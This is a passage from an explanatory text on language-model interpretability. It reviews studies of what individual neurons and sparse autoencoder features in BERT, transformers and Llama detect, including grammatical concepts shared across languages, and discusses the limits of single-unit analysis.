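None of these units has passed the test, although some might if someone ran it. Comparing whole networks gives better evidence, but TEXTUAL could score higher than VISUAL on dependency contexts just because more of its units detect words such as "a" and "on". This explanation would fit the omission scores, where TEXTUAL gave relatively more weight to function words.

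### Skip n-grams in BERT

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) used a program instead of a human reader to find frequent patterns. They ran 82 million sentences from six corpora through BERT-base and kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest average activation for each of its 9,216 units. The program then searched these sentences for skip n-grams, which are sequences of words or part-of-speech tags that may have others between them. For example, "going to have" also matches "going back to have".

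Here are two of the units with grammatical names:

| Unit | Frequent patterns | Share of the named word class (all corpora) | Average sentence length (all corpora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noun", layer 3 | "Sir William", "Sir John" | 91.7% nouns (27.7%) | 3.8 (18.9) |
| "Verb", layer 6 | "going to have", "we have to" | 29.8% verbs (14.2%) | 6.4 (18.9) |

The sentences that activate the noun unit are mostly fragments of three or four words, with many names. The unit could be responding to names, titles or short sentences, and Oba and colleagues note that it responds to people's names. The verb unit seems more likely to be tracking syntax. Its most frequent tag patterns include a pronoun, "to" and a verb, and many different words can fit these patterns. But "going", "got", "need" and "have" recur in its lists, and nobody checked whether the unit also responds to "going to London", where a noun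 follows "to".

Other units activate according to the source or topic of the text. Social media supplied 82.2 per cent of the sentences listed for one unit, but only about 2 per cent of the corpus. The clusters behind the BERT illusion may partly explain such units, since each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space.

Oba and colleagues repeated the analysis on a BERT whose weights were random except for its word embeddings, and on one they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets. They scored each unit by how far its sentences over-represented any one part of speech. This selectivity was higher in deeper layers of the pretrained network but didn't vary by layer in the random one, so pretraining must have produced the difference.

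That seems to contradict probing studies, in which lower layers did better at parts of speech. Oba and colleagues suggest that probes benefit from units that respond evenly to all parts of speech. The methods also differ in that a probe labels individual words, while Oba and colleagues ranked whole sentences. A deep unit that prefers lists of names or legal titles would therefore count as selective for nouns.

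The sentiment results are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning made units in the deeper layers more selective for positive or negative text, while the shallow layers remained insensitive to sentiment. This is good evidence that the training task caused the specialisation, because changing the task changed what the units responded to.

### Changing agreement and tense

Agreement is useful for studying syntax because the verb depends on a subject that may be several words away. Sajjad and colleagues report that Lakretz and colleagues (2019) used ablation to find units in an LSTM that capture subject–verb agreement, selecting those whose removal changed the model's prediction. This is stronger evidence than a list of contexts that activate a unit, because it connects the unit to the model's grammatical choice.

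Sajjad and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bau and colleagues changed the values of tense units in a translation model, turning its output from present to past tense. Bau and colleagues also found units for gender and number and used them to control the output. The tense experiment shows that these units influence tense, but the model may also need other units to decide which tense is right.

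### From surface patterns to topics

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied meaning by having people read the contexts that most strongly activated neurons in every feed-forward (MLP) layer of a transformer. They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value, on the idea that the key recognises a pattern and the value stores a prediction about what follows.

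Their model has 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each, and learned from Wikipedia articles. They chose ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in total, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled each as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a topic:

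| Layer | Pattern | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with "substitutes" | shallow |
| 6 | military text that ends with "base" or "bases" | both |
| 10 | something is part of a group | semantic |
| 13 | ends with a time range | semantic |
| 16 | television shows | semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

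Finding a pattern for all 160 neurons is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pattern needed only three matches out of 25, only one student read each list, and there were no random lists for comparison. In the BERT experiment, at least one of two annotators found a theme in about half of the random lists. These weaknesses explain the difference between layers less easily, unless the students expected it and labelled patterns accordingly.

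Geva and colleagues removed the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 contexts of each of 1,600 neurons and measured the change in activation. Removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which fits the students' labels. A neuron that detects "substitutes" at the end of the text should lose its activation when that word is removed, while one that responds to a topic can still be activated by the other words.

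Geva and colleagues also used each neuron's output weights to find the token it promotes most, then compared that token with the one that came next in the neuron's top context. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Some upper-layer neurons therefore connect a pattern to its likely continuation, but for most of them the two tokens differed.

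Voita and colleagues object that the key-value description of feed-forward layers doesn't fit every neuron. Some neurons are active at certain positions regardless of the text, so they have no textual pattern as a key, and their output weights don't seem to encode a meaningful prediction. Voita and colleagues conclude that the role of these layers is still poorly understood.

### Grammatical features across languages

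Studies of current models have largely moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to study how large language models process language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models use the same features for number, gender and tense in different languages.

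This makes the first half of the syntactic test much stricter. A feature that detects particular spellings won't respond to plurals in both English and Turkish, because the words and endings differ. But plurals share a meaning, so grammatical gender, which often doesn't depend on meaning, is a better case for syntax. The French word for "table", for example, is feminine.

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, which learned mainly from English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, using sentences with grammatical labels. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's decision. A simple version of the estimate is

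$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where $m$ is the probe's score, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's activation on the original sentence and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its activation on a contrasting one. If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation and the activation drops from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that follows the slope along the way.

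Researchers compared the 32 most influential features for each concept across languages. The intersection over union of two languages' lists was as high as 50 per cent, or about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it.

They then ablated features to see how much the probes depended on them. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy for Llama to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

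These ablations show what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore set features for tense, number or gender to unusually high or low values while the model was translating. They report that this changed the intended property in the output, with few side effects on other grammatical properties. Some overlap between concepts is unavoidable, because many languages mark gender and number on the same word. The features for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6 per cent, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent across pairs of concepts.

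The autoencoders' training text may exaggerate how much the model's features are shared across languages. The autoencoders were trained on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they saw few examples from which to learn features for grammar that English lacks. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee separate features for each language's grammar. Retraining them on text balanced across languages would be a better check.

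A model can have both features shared across languages and features specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found features specific to single languages and used them to control which language a model writes in. A model could use one feature to write in French and another, shared with German, to make a noun plural.

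### Localised and distributed knowledge

The number of units that represent a concept seems to vary by concept. Sajjad and colleagues report that in translation models, articles and months of the year are concentrated in fewer units, while nouns and events are spread over many. Articles and months are small, fixed sets of words, so a few units can cover them. Architecture also affects where the units are. In BERT, linguistic information is spread across the layers, while in XLNet, another transformer, a few layers hold most of the units for a given concept.

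Even when single units have clear themes, the prediction usually comes from many units together. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

A search for single units can miss distributed knowledge. Suppose a layer has 768 units, and plural nouns differ from singular ones by 4 standard deviations along one direction, with the difference split equally among the units and independent noise in each. A classifier that uses the whole direction gets 97.7 per cent of nouns right. Each unit shifts by only 4/√768, or 0.14 standard deviations, so a classifier that uses one unit gets only 52.9 per cent right. The contexts that activate a unit most would contain only slightly more plurals than a random sample.

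*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) covers a property outside grammar, whether a model's answer is correct. It reports that no single autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small explained as much as 6 per cent of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35 per cent. Studying features instead of neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that a property will have its own unit.

The autoencoder can also learn unsuitable directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares features with a known set of concepts. Ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than those of autoencoders trained with the concept labels. The activations contained the information in both cases, so an analyst who relied on the ordinary features could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't learned a concept.

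Failing to find a unit for a rule is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule. Na and colleagues didn't expect to find a unit for every word and phrase, because words and phrases far outnumber units. The corpus may also lack the sentences that would reveal the unit. Captions rarely put a long clause between a subject and its verb, so they are a poor place to look for units that track long-distance agreement.

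A failed search is good evidence that no single unit tracks a construction closely if the analyst checked every unit in every layer on sentences with and without the construction, and the same procedure found units for simpler concepts such as articles. To find out whether the model follows the agreement rule, the analyst can test its behaviour by having it choose between "is" and "are" in new sentences with misleading nouns between subject and verb. If it chooses correctly and no single unit accounts for the choice, the analyst can next look for a direction or a group of units that does, and change it to see whether the verb changes too.
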